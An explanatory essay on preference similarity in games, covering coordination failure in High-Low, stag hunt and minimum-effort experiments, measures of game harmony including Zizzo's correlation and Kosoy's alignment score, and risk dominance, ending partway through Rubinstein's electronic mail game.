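# Preference similarity and welfare in multi-player games: when aligned players still coordinate badly

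## Games, equilibria and what it means for players to want the same thing

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what other parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, other social scientists and biologists have used it since. Much of its best-known work deals with conflicts of interest. Preference similarity, the extent to which players rank the possible outcomes, and gambles over them, in the same way, has had less attention, perhaps because its benefits seem obvious. Players who want the same thing often do well together, but even players with identical preferences can end up with a result that all of them dislike, and bringing preferences closer together sometimes changes nothing or makes matters worse. In any particular case, we therefore need to ask whether greater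 similarity raises each player's payoff and, if it doesn't, what goes wrong.

### One game with a good equilibrium and a bad one

Suppose two players, Ana and Ben, each choose High or Low without seeing the other's choice. High and Low are their strategies. Each pair of choices leads to an outcome, which gives each player a payoff, a number that stands for how much that player likes the outcome. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

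| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The High-Low game (often "Hi-Lo") is a common-payoff game, which means both players receive the same payoff in every outcome and so have identical preferences.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against a given choice by the others. If Ben plays High, Ana gets 2 from High and 0 from Low, so her best response is High. If Ben plays Low, she gets 0 from High and 1 from Low, so her best response is Low. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. High-High and Low-Low are both Nash equilibria. At Low-Low, if Ana alone switches to High, her payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same is true for Ben. They would both gain by switching together, but a Nash equilibrium only rules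 out gains from one player switching alone.

In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If Ben plays High with probability *p*, Ana expects 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, and these are equal at *p* = 1/3. When both play High with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 2/3, less than the 1 each gets at Low-Low.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Only High-High qualifies here. It also has the highest welfare, which is the sum or average of the players' payoffs, with a total of 4 compared with 2 for Low-Low. If Ana and Ben end up at Low-Low, the result is a coordination failure, an outcome that all players like less than another they could have reached together.

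When players have identical preferences, as in a common-payoff game, and finitely many strategies, any outcome with the highest payoff is an equilibrium because no player can gain by deviating from it. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* extends this result to agents who act over several steps on behalf of one organisation. They always have a joint strategy that is best for each of them, and it is both Pareto-optimal and a Nash equilibrium. Identical preferences therefore guarantee that a good equilibrium exists, but this argument does not rule out bad ones.

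### Why High is hard to justify

In experiments, virtually everyone in Ana and Ben's position plays High, as Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. The puzzle is how to derive that choice from the usual premises that each player maximises their own payoff and that both know this about each other. Each player has a reason to play High only if they expect the other to play it. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle, and the players' shared preference for High-High doesn't break it.

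Ana can't consistently justify playing High by assuming that Ben is equally likely to play High or Low. On that assumption, High gives her an expected payoff of 1 and Low gives her ½, so she plays High. But Ben can follow this reasoning and will reply with High for certain, which contradicts her assumption. Gold and Colman prefer team reasoning, in which each player asks "What do we want?" and then does their part in it. This works if each player knows that the other reasons the same way. It changes how the players reason and leaves their preferences, which were already as close as possible, unchanged.

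Whether Ana and Ben reach High-High or Low-Low therefore depends on what each believes the other will do. Ana expects to do better with Low whenever she thinks the chance of Ben playing High is below one third. Strategic uncertainty is this doubt about what others will do, even when their preferences are known. It is a little artificial in a game with two players and four cells, but less so with more players or a larger penalty for guessing wrong.

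### Opposed interests and mixed ones

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player can gain only at the other's expense. In Matching Pennies, Ana and Ben each show heads or tails. Ana wins a penny from Ben if the coins match and loses one to him if they don't. The payoffs always add up to zero, so no outcome is worse than another for both players. Every outcome is therefore Pareto-optimal, and coordination failure is impossible. Such games can have several equilibria, but a given player's payoff is the same in all of them. Two players with completely opposed preferences therefore never face the problem of landing on the wrong equilibrium, even though players with identical preferences can.

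The prisoner's dilemma lies in between. In the usual story, the police hold two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. With the payoffs that Robert Axelrod popularised, where "cooperate" means staying silent and "defect" means informing, the table is:

| | Ben: Cooperate | Ben: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana: Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana gets more by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 rather than 3 if he cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if he defects. Ben faces the same choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both prefer mutual cooperation. Players in High-Low can also end up with an outcome that both like less, Low-Low, but the better outcome in that game is an equilibrium, and confidence in each other is enough to sustain it. Confidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma,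 because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

The two suspects rank the outcomes differently because each wants their own release, although in a sense they have the same tastes. Similar preferences must therefore mean similar rankings of outcomes for the whole group. Otherwise, any two people who both want the last seat on a train would count as having a shared goal.

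### Three things that pass for shared preferences

Players want the same thing in the strictest sense when their payoffs are identical in every outcome, as in High-Low. People also say players share preferences when they merely rank the equilibria the same way. The stag hunt is the standard example. In Robert Aumann's version, which Gold and Colman discuss, two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both chase hares. If they split, the lone stag hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the stag. *Cooperation and bounded recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) defines a two-person game as having "common interests" when one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The stag hunt meets this condition, which requires the players to agree on the best outcome but not on how to rank the others.

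A hunter should go for the stag only if the other will do so with probability above 7/8, whereas a player in High-Low should choose High if the other will do so with probability above 1/3. Talk is also less useful in the stag hunt. If Ana plans to play Low in High-Low, she wants Ben to play Low too, so she has no motive to mislead him. But a hunter who plans to chase hares still wants the other to hunt the stag, since he then gets 8 rather than 7. Aumann concluded that hearing a hunter announce "stag" tells the other nothing about what that hunter will do.

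Concern for the other player's payoff is a separate matter. A player with altruism coefficient α puts weight 1 − α on their own payoff and α on the other player's, so a selfish player has α = 0. Gold and Colman point out that altruism changes nothing in High-Low. The two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so any weighted average of them is the same number, and Low-Low remains an equilibrium between perfect altruists.

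In the prisoner's dilemma above, if both players' concern coefficients exceed 0.4, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both are between 0.2 and 0.4, each wants to cooperate against a defector and defect against a cooperator, so in every equilibrium without randomising, one player cooperates and the other defects. If both are below 0.2, each still does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

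Weighting each other's payoffs has less effect on the stag hunt. At α = ½ each hunter cares about the average payoff, so both get 9 if they hunt the stag, 7 if they hunt hares and 4 if they split. This is a common-payoff game in which both hunting hares is still an equilibrium. Gold and Colman describe such a High-Low game as the best one can hope for from this weighting. That is slightly too pessimistic, since the hare equilibrium disappears when α exceeds 7/8, but an α that high makes each hunter nearly indifferent to their own catch.

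Unselfish people can still have different preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá. Each nominates a city for aid. The donation is largest if they name the same city, smaller if each names the other's, and smallest if each names her own. The saints care little about themselves, but they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. The entry also says that payoffs should include everything a player cares about from the start. If one player really cares about another, that concern is already in her payoffs, so we can't appeal to it again to argue that she is playing a different game.

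### What the numbers mean

Payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 mean that Ana likes High-High best and is indifferent between Low-Low for certain and a fair coin toss between High-High and a mismatch, since ½ × 2 = 1. Preferences in this sense are rankings of gambles. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses this definition, together with the textbook result that two payoff functions *u* and *u′* represent the same preferences exactly when *u′* = *au* + *b* for some positive *a* and some constant *b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Ana's payoffs become 10, 5 and 0, her preferences stay the same. Her numbers no longer match Ben's, but they still agree about every gamble, and rescaling her payoffs restores the common-payoff table.

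Payoffs of 10, 1 and 0 would represent different preferences, even though the order of the outcomes is the same. A player with these payoffs would give up a guaranteed Low-Low for a 30% chance of High-High, while Ana, whose payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, would not. Such a player would also play High whenever the chance of the other player doing so was above 1/11, a much lower threshold than Ana's. Two players can therefore agree on the order of all the outcomes and still differ in how much risk they will take to reach the best one.

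Some changes to a game's payoffs alter a player's preferences over outcomes but not their best responses. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of a game played for dollars. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 5, or adding 10 dollars to them whenever player 2 uses his third strategy, does not change player 1's best responses. The added money depends only on what player 2 does, so it gives player 1 no reason to act differently. Tewolde proved that, among methods that alter each payoff separately, rescalings and additions of this kind are the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game.

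Subtracting 3 from each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other cooperates, and adding 2 whenever the other defects, turns it into a common-payoff game without changing any best response. Both players now get 0 from mutual cooperation, 2 when exactly one defects and 3 from mutual defection, so both like mutual defection best. Someone who knew only the players' best responses therefore couldn't tell whether mutual defection was worse for both than mutual cooperation or exactly what they wanted.

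### Adding up payoffs

Rescaling payoffs can also change which outcome has the higher total welfare. Suppose one outcome gives Ana 2 and Ben 1, and another gives Ana 1 and Ben 3. The totals are 3 and 4, so the second looks better. Multiplying Ana's payoffs by 5 changes nobody's preferences, but the totals become 11 and 8, so the first now looks better. Calling either outcome better overall because of its total assumes that a unit of Ana's payoff counts as much as a unit of Ben's, and their preferences don't justify that assumption. Minutes or dollars provide a natural unit, but treating a dollar as equally important to everyone is still an assumption.

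High-High is better than Low-Low on any scale because both players prefer it, so one can identify a coordination failure without weighing one player's welfare against another's. When some players gain and others lose, ranking the outcomes requires assuming that welfare can be compared between players.

Two equilibria can give the same total payoff, as when two drivers could both keep left or both keep right. Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, studied games with smooth payoffs in which players choose from a continuous range. The paper proves that in sufficiently varied classes of these games, different equilibria without randomising typically have different total payoffs, so welfare depends on which one the players reach. The result also holds for many other ways of combining payoffs, including sums that count one player five times as heavily as another.

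Picking the wrong equilibrium is only one way for similar players to do badly. Sourbut and colleagues proved that there are games with a single equilibrium in which the players' preferences are arbitrarily close to perfect agreement, on a numerical measure of similarity, while the welfare lost approaches the full difference between the best and worst possible. The traveller's dilemma illustrates the problem. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number in dollars, except that if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 dollars more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4 dollars, so they mostly prefer the same outcomes. But whenever both name the same number above 2, either player could gain a dollar by going one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

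## Four small games scored for how well the players' interests agree

Common-payoff games and zero-sum games are the two extremes of preference similarity, and most games fall between them. Placing every game on that scale with a single number would let us check whether players whose interests agree more also do better, and researchers have proposed several such measures. High-Low, Matching Pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are small enough to score by hand, but the score for each of the last two varies sharply from one measure to another.

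The stag hunt below has simpler payoffs than Aumann's version. A hunter who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, while one who hunts the stag gets 4 if the other helps and 0 otherwise.

| | Ben: Stag | Ben: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ana: Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

### Correlating the payoffs

Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, observed that players can be unsure what others will do because they face a coordination problem or because their interests conflict. He wanted a number for the conflict alone, and called the property it measures game harmony. The number reflects how closely the players' payoffs rise and fall together across every cell of the table. Equilibrium payoffs alone would be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 in equilibrium, so their interests would seem to agree perfectly. With two players, the simplest version of the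 measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between Ana's payoffs and Ben's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's four payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 2.25. We subtract the mean from each payoff and multiply the two players' deviations in each cell.

| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Ana's deviation | Ben's deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
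| Cooperate, Defect | −2.25 | 2.75 | −6.1875 |
| Defect, Cooperate | 2.75 | −2.25 | −6.1875 |
| Defect, Defect | −1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5625 |

The products add up to −10.25. Each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. The same calculation gives 1 for High-Low and −1 for Matching Pennies. In the stag hunt the products are 2.25, −1.25, −1.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

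Rescaling a player's payoffs or adding a constant to them changes neither the player's preferences nor the correlation. In Zizzo's example of perfect harmony, one player's payoffs are 4, 1, 1 and 2, and the other's are half as large (2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1).

Zizzo also considered correlating the ranks of the payoffs rather than the payoffs themselves. This gives −0.8 for the prisoner's dilemma but 0.5 for the stag hunt, so whether the stag hunters' interests agree depends on which correlation we use. Ranking discards information about the players' attitudes to gambles, which seems a serious loss because the difficulty of the stag hunt is the risk of hunting alone.

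For larger groups, Zizzo averaged the correlations over all pairs of players. This average can't reach −1, because two players who are both opposed to a third have something in common. Its minimum for *n* players is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three players and about −0.11 for ten. A score near zero in a large group may therefore be close to the lowest possible.

### Harmony and cooperation in experiments

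The correlation helps predict how people play, even if it is flawed as a definition. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2002) tested it on a set of well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a coordination game, three trust games and Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way. Simple harmony measures explained at least two thirds of the variance in average cooperation rates across games.

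Famous games are an easier test than games with randomly generated payoffs, because theorists picked the famous ones for being so different from one another. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, reports that the correlation between harmony and cooperation rates was above 0.8 across the well-known games but as low as 0.55 across random ones. For ten games with three strategies per player, eight of them random, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.63. A correlation of 0.6 explains a bit more than a third of the variance. Zizzo and Tan (2007), in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games*, explained around half of the variance in mean cooperation rates after separating data from Oxford and Frankfurt-Oder by experiment, country and what the participants had learned from earlier play. All of these results concern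 averages over many people, so they are much less useful for predicting what a particular pair will do.

Harmony did better within the prisoner's dilemma alone, where Zizzo reports that it explains some 80% of the variance in Rapoport and Chammah's data from 1965. But Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, still described knowledge of how payoffs affect cooperation in that game as incomplete, and ran three experiments with 1,993 participants to fill the gap.

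Zizzo suggests that harmony predicts cooperation because people treat a harmonious game like the pure coordination games they remember, or because harmony makes team reasoning more likely. His model assumes the second link rather than deriving it, so it shows that this explanation is coherent but not that it is right.

Some of the earliest laboratory games point the other way. Between 1959 and 1962, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues had people play a game in which cooperating was better for each player whatever the other did, and mutual cooperation was also best for the pair. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* recounts that participants frequently gave up some of their own payoff to cut their opponent's by more. Presumably many wanted to come out ahead. If so, the payoffs in the experimenters' table did not match the players' preferences, and a correlation computed from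 them overstated how well the players' interests agreed. Zizzo and Tan's measures are also based on money, so they have the same weakness whenever players care about something else.

### Splitting the prisoner's dilemma in two

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) splits a two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. The cooperative part gives both players the average of their two payoffs in each cell. The competitive part gives each player half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so it is a zero-sum game. The two parts add up to the original payoffs.

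| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Original | Common-payoff part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, Defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect, Cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common-payoff part, defecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 if the other player defects. In the zero-sum part, defecting raises it by 2.5 in either case. The gain exceeds the loss by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, which are the familiar temptations to defect in the original game.

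Kalai and Kalai used the split to propose what two players should each receive if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. They add the best payoff in the common-payoff part to what each player can secure in the zero-sum part. For the prisoner's dilemma that is 3 + 0, so each gets 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. For the stag hunt it is 4 each. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, point out that players can't always reach this value without side payments. The suspects in the usual prisoner's dilemma story also can't make binding agreements.

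The split also explains the correlations. Let C be the sum of one player's squared deviations from the mean in the common-payoff part, and Z the same sum in the zero-sum part. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as in all four games here, the correlation is (C − Z)/(C + Z). In the prisoner's dilemma, C is 2.25 and Z is 12.5, which gives −0.69 again. In the stag hunt, both are 4.5, so the correlation is 0 because the shared stake and the conflict are equally large.

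Zizzo models altruism by adding a fraction *w* of the other player's payoff to each player's own, which multiplies the common-payoff part by 1 + *w* and the zero-sum part by 1 − *w*. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at an altruism coefficient of 0.4, which corresponds to *w* = 2/3 and a correlation of 0.64. Zizzo proved that in any finite two-player game, the outcome with the highest total payoff becomes an equilibrium once *w* is large enough, and that *w* = 1 is always enough.

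Unlike the correlation, the split depends on the units. In Zizzo's example of perfect harmony, the players have identical preferences, but one player's payoffs are twice the other's. Splitting that game still leaves a zero-sum part, with 1 and −1 in the best cell. Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by assuming the players can transfer payoff to each other one for one, as with money that both value at the same constant rate. Without a common unit of this kind, we can't say how much of a game is conflict.

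### Outcomes that nobody would choose

The correlation gives every cell of the table equal weight, as if the players picked their strategies at random, so outcomes that will never happen can distort the score. Suppose Ana has a third strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, Wreck, which gives both players −10 whatever Ben does. She would never use it, since Defect always gives her at least 1, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But the correlation rises from −0.69 to 0.88, because the players agree that Wreck would be terrible.

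Listing the same strategy twice can also change the score. If each stag hunter has two identical ways of hunting hares, the correlation falls from 0 to −0.11. If they have two identical ways of hunting the stag instead, it rises to 0.16. Zizzo acknowledges this and suggests merging equivalent strategies before computing the correlation. Merging would remove the duplicates but not Wreck, which isn't equivalent to any other strategy. Deleting strategies that are always worse than another would remove Wreck, but it would also reduce the prisoner's dilemma to one cell, mutual defection, leaving nothing to correlate.

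A deeper objection is that the correlation depends partly on payoffs a player can't influence. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, separate out the "nonstrategic" part of each player's payoff, which depends only on what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana averages 4 over her two strategies if Ben cooperates and 0.5 if he defects. Subtracting those averages, and doing the same for Ben, changes the correlation from −0.69 to 0.1 without changing any best response. The earlier adjustment that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a common-payoff game raises the correlation to 1.

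A good score should include nonstrategic payoffs, even though they can be ignored when predicting what selfish, rational players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the nonstrategic part is the harm each player does to the other by defecting, and this harm is why mutual defection is a bad result. A score that ignored it would have to be the same for the prisoner's dilemma and for its common-payoff twin, where both players like mutual defection best.

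### Scoring what a player does for the other

In 2021, participants in an online discussion about AI safety discussed how to place any two-player game on a scale from zero-sum to common-payoff. One suggested using the correlation between the players' payoffs. Others objected to the question because the payoff table already settles what each player wants. But players don't always act on their payoffs. If a hunter plays Hare against Stag out of spite or confusion, his partner gets 0 instead of 4, even though the hunter's own payoffs are the same as any other hunter's.

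Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, proposed a score for this kind of conduct. To score Ben's alignment with Ana, hold Ana's strategy fixed, and find the lowest and highest payoffs that Ben could have given her. His score is

(Ana's actual payoff − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Ben's score towards Ana is 1 if he gave her the highest payoff he could, given her move, and 0 if he gave her the lowest. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben's cooperation gets Ana 3 instead of 0 if she cooperates, and 5 instead of 1 if she defects. Ben therefore scores 1 whenever he cooperates and 0 whenever he defects. Unlike a correlation, the score can differ in the two directions. For example, if Ana cooperates and Ben defects, she scores 1 towards him and he scores 0 towards her.

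The formula doesn't include Ben's own payoffs. He scores 1 whether he cooperates because he cares about Ana, by mistake, or under threat, so the score measures his conduct rather than his incentives. Kosoy brought incentives back in by assuming something about how Ben plays, such as that he chooses his best response to Ana's strategy or that the two are in equilibrium.

Assuming equilibrium play leaves the score undefined in Matching Pennies. Both players show heads half the time, so Ana expects 0 whatever Ben does. The lowest and highest payoffs he can give her are therefore equal, and the score becomes 0/0. Another participant suggested counting such cases as 1, since Ben can't hurt Ana even if he tries, but that would give a perfect score to two players whose interests are completely opposed. Kosoy instead proposed letting Ben move after seeing Ana's choice. Ben then always takes her penny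 and scores 0.

Another way to score a game is to take the best total the players could reach together and subtract the sum of what each would get in their own favourite outcome. The score is never positive, and it measures how far the players are from being able to have everything they want at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6, from mutual cooperation, and the favourites add up to 5 + 5 = 10, so the score is −4. Like the split, this score depends on the units, and doubling the stakes would make it −8.

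| | Payoff correlation | Rank correlation | Best total minus sum of favourites | Ben's score towards Ana if he best-responds to her move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | −0.8 | −4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 after Stag, 0/0 after Hare |

The stag hunt is in the middle of the scale by correlation but at the top by totals, because both hunters have the same favourite outcome. Zero-sum games and the prisoner's dilemma have similar values on Kosoy's score but quite different correlations. The measures differ because agreement between players' interests can mean that they have the same favourite outcome, that their payoffs move together across the whole table, or that one player serves the other by serving himself. All three meanings concern collective alignment, the similarity among players in one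 game. Individual alignment, between an agent and the principal it acts for, needs a separate comparison.

### Equal scores in very different games

Suppose Ana gets 1 from going up and 0 from going down, Ben gets 1 from going right and 0 from going left, and neither's choice affects the other's payoff. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, just as in the stag hunt. But here each player takes their own 1, and they don't need to coordinate. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the players have no stake in each other's choices, or that they have a large shared stake and an equally large conflict.

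A higher correlation doesn't make it easier to settle on an equilibrium either. Ana and Ben get nothing unless they choose the same evening out. She gets 2 and he gets 1 at her favourite, and the payoffs are reversed at his. Their correlation is 0.64, far above the stag hunt's 0, but unlike the stag hunters, they disagree on which equilibrium is better.

High-Low has the top score on every measure in the table, yet Low-Low is still one of its equilibria. Kosoy's score does not reveal this problem. If Ana plays Low, Ben helps her most by playing Low too, so both score a perfect 1 at Low-Low. Like the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the formula holds one player's strategy fixed while the other's varies, so it does not count gains that require both players to change strategy. Stag hunters with *w* = 1 also have a correlation of 1, and both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. In laboratory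 experiments, groups do get stuck at the worse equilibrium in games of this type.

Comparing the players' total with the best total available would reveal the loss. At Low-Low they get 2 out of a possible 4. But mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also falls short, with 2 out of 6, because the players' interests conflict. The size of the shortfall therefore doesn't show whether the cause is conflicting interests or poor coordination.

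Zizzo set out to measure conflict separately from coordination, so his number doesn't measure coordination. Even his example of perfect harmony has a second equilibrium, in which both players get half of what they could have had. The gap between equilibria can be much wider. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick one of twenty options and get paid only when they match, with 20 each for the first option, 19 for the second and so on down to 1. Their payoffs have a correlation of 1. The game has twenty equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in the worst of these each player gets a twentieth of the best payoff.

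## Groups that agree on the best outcome and settle on the worst

A long list of ranked equilibria does no harm if people reliably find the best one. Two people often do, but larger groups can fail badly. The best-known evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, who had groups of 14 to 16 students play what economists now call the minimum-effort game. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

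0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) compares the game to a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived. All the members want it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for the last one.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
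|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone's favourite outcome is for all to choose 7 and earn $1.30. Nobody gains by deviating from it, because a student who drops to 6 while the rest stay at 7 gets only $1.20. But any other effort level is also an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. When all are at 1, a student who moves up to 2 alone doesn't raise the lowest effort and loses 10 cents. The game therefore has seven equilibria in which nobody randomises, and each is worth 10 cents more to every player than the one below it.

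The groups played ten rounds, and the experimenters announced the lowest effort after each one. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students had fallen to an effort of 1, which was the most common final choice in every group. They were then earning at most 70 cents a round, a little over half of what every student could have earned.

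Some of the groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lower a player's payoff. In the first round 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the earlier collapse. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds, so recent experience of high effort did not prevent another collapse.

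Group size mattered a great deal. Under the same payoff formula, 90% of the students in fixed pairs reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of later experiments, lists several teams that reproduced the collapse with the same payoffs in groups of 6 to 14.

### Why one more unit of effort is a bad bet

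A student who raises her effort by one unit pays 10 cents for certain. She gets 20 cents back only if every other student's effort is at least as high as her new level. The extra unit is therefore worth its cost only if she thinks this is more likely than not.

In a pair, she needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure that the other person will choose the higher effort. In a group of sixteen, the largest in the experiment, she needs to be that sure that all fifteen others will. If each of them is 95% likely to choose it, independently of the rest, the chance that all fifteen do is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so she should hold back. Each would have to be about 95.5% reliable for the higher effort to be worthwhile. In the smallest groups, with thirteen others who are each 95% reliable, the chance is about 51%, which is just high enough.

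The players in this calculation aren't lazy, and they don't doubt that the others want the best outcome. But any player who holds back because of the calculation becomes one of the unreliable players that the others must account for in theirs.

This explains why careful players might start low, but not why effort kept falling. In Crawford's model, players begin with different guesses about what the others will do. After each round the group's lowest effort is announced, and each player moves part of the way from their last effort towards it, with some random variation that shrinks with experience. The lowest of sixteen scattered efforts is always below a typical one, so every announcement pulls effort down. By the time the players can predict each other well, effort is near the lowest level possible and no player gains by raising theirs alone.

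Paying people according to the group's median effort removes most of this downward pull, because the median stays close to a typical choice even when choices are scattered. In a related experiment by the same team, people in groups of nine earned more the higher the median was and the closer their own effort was to it. Each group stayed near its first-round median, which was usually not the best one. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the median game also had much steeper penalties for large errors, including negative payoffs, so the use of the median was not the only difference between the games.

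One determined student probably couldn't have pulled a large group back up. Staying at 7 while the lowest effort is 1 costs that student 60 cents a round, and the others can't see the sacrifice when only the minimum is announced. In some sessions the experimenters announced everyone's effort, but this made little difference. Players in fixed pairs also learned only the lower of their two efforts, so a partner at 1 couldn't see the sacrifice either. But a player who holds out in a pair is waiting for only one person. As soon as the partner tries a higher effort, the minimum rises and both earn more.

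### When the worse equilibrium is the safer one

In their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons for choosing one equilibrium over another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in the others. In a game with two players and two strategies each, it is risk-dominant if, roughly, each player needs less confidence that the other will play their part in it.

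In the stag hunt where hunting hares yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, a hunter who believes the other will hunt the stag with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 4*p* from hunting it too. This exceeds 3 only if *p* is above 3/4. Hunting hares is the best response to a much wider range of beliefs, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant even though both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium.

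Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, give the general threshold for symmetric games of this kind. If a player loses *d*₁ by deviating alone from the better equilibrium and *d*₂ by deviating alone from the worse one, the better equilibrium requires confidence of at least

ρ = *d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

The better equilibrium is risk-dominant when ρ is below one half. In the stag hunt, *d*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is 3, so ρ is again 3/4 and the better equilibrium is not risk-dominant. In High-Low, *d*₁ is 2 and *d*₂ is 1, so ρ is 1/3 and High-High is both better and safer. For two neighbouring efforts in the paired minimum-effort game, ρ is exactly one half, so neither effort is safer than the other. This may partly explain why the efforts of players who changed partners drifted without a trend.

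Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority because they thought rational players would not settle for an equilibrium that was worse for all of them. Crawford compared payoff dominance and risk dominance with what van Huyck's students did. Payoff dominance selects effort 7, which 31% of the students in large groups chose in the first round. Risk dominance selects effort 1, which only 2% chose in the first round but most chose by the end. Risk dominance therefore describes people's first choices poorly, but it predicts fairly well where a large group ends up after learning from its failures.

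### Confirmations that never suffice

Everyone in these experiments knew the payoff table and knew that the others knew it. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied what happens when this shared knowledge is very slightly incomplete.

In a numerical version of his game, Ana and Ben each choose A or B. On ordinary days, each gets 2 if both choose A. On rare days, say one in ten, each gets 2 if both choose B. Anyone who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 3, and all other payoffs are 0. Their interests coincide in both cases, but only Ana learns which kind of day it is.

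On a rare day, Ana's computer automatically sends Ben's a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent but not whether the last one arrived.

The argument that they will never choose B goes up one message at a time:

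1. On an ordinary day Ana has nothing to gain from B, so she chooses A.
2. If Ben hears nothing, the day is almost certainly ordinary, so he chooses A too.
3. Now suppose it is a rare day and Ana gets no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability 1%, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99%. The chance that Ben heard nothing is therefore slightly above one half, and in that case he chooses A. Even if he would choose B in the other case, B gives Ana an expected loss of about 0.5. She chooses A.
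4. Ben, having received one message and heard no more, faces the same problem. His own confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than Ana's reply to it, and if it did, Ana chooses A by step 3. So Ben chooses A, and the argument continues without end.

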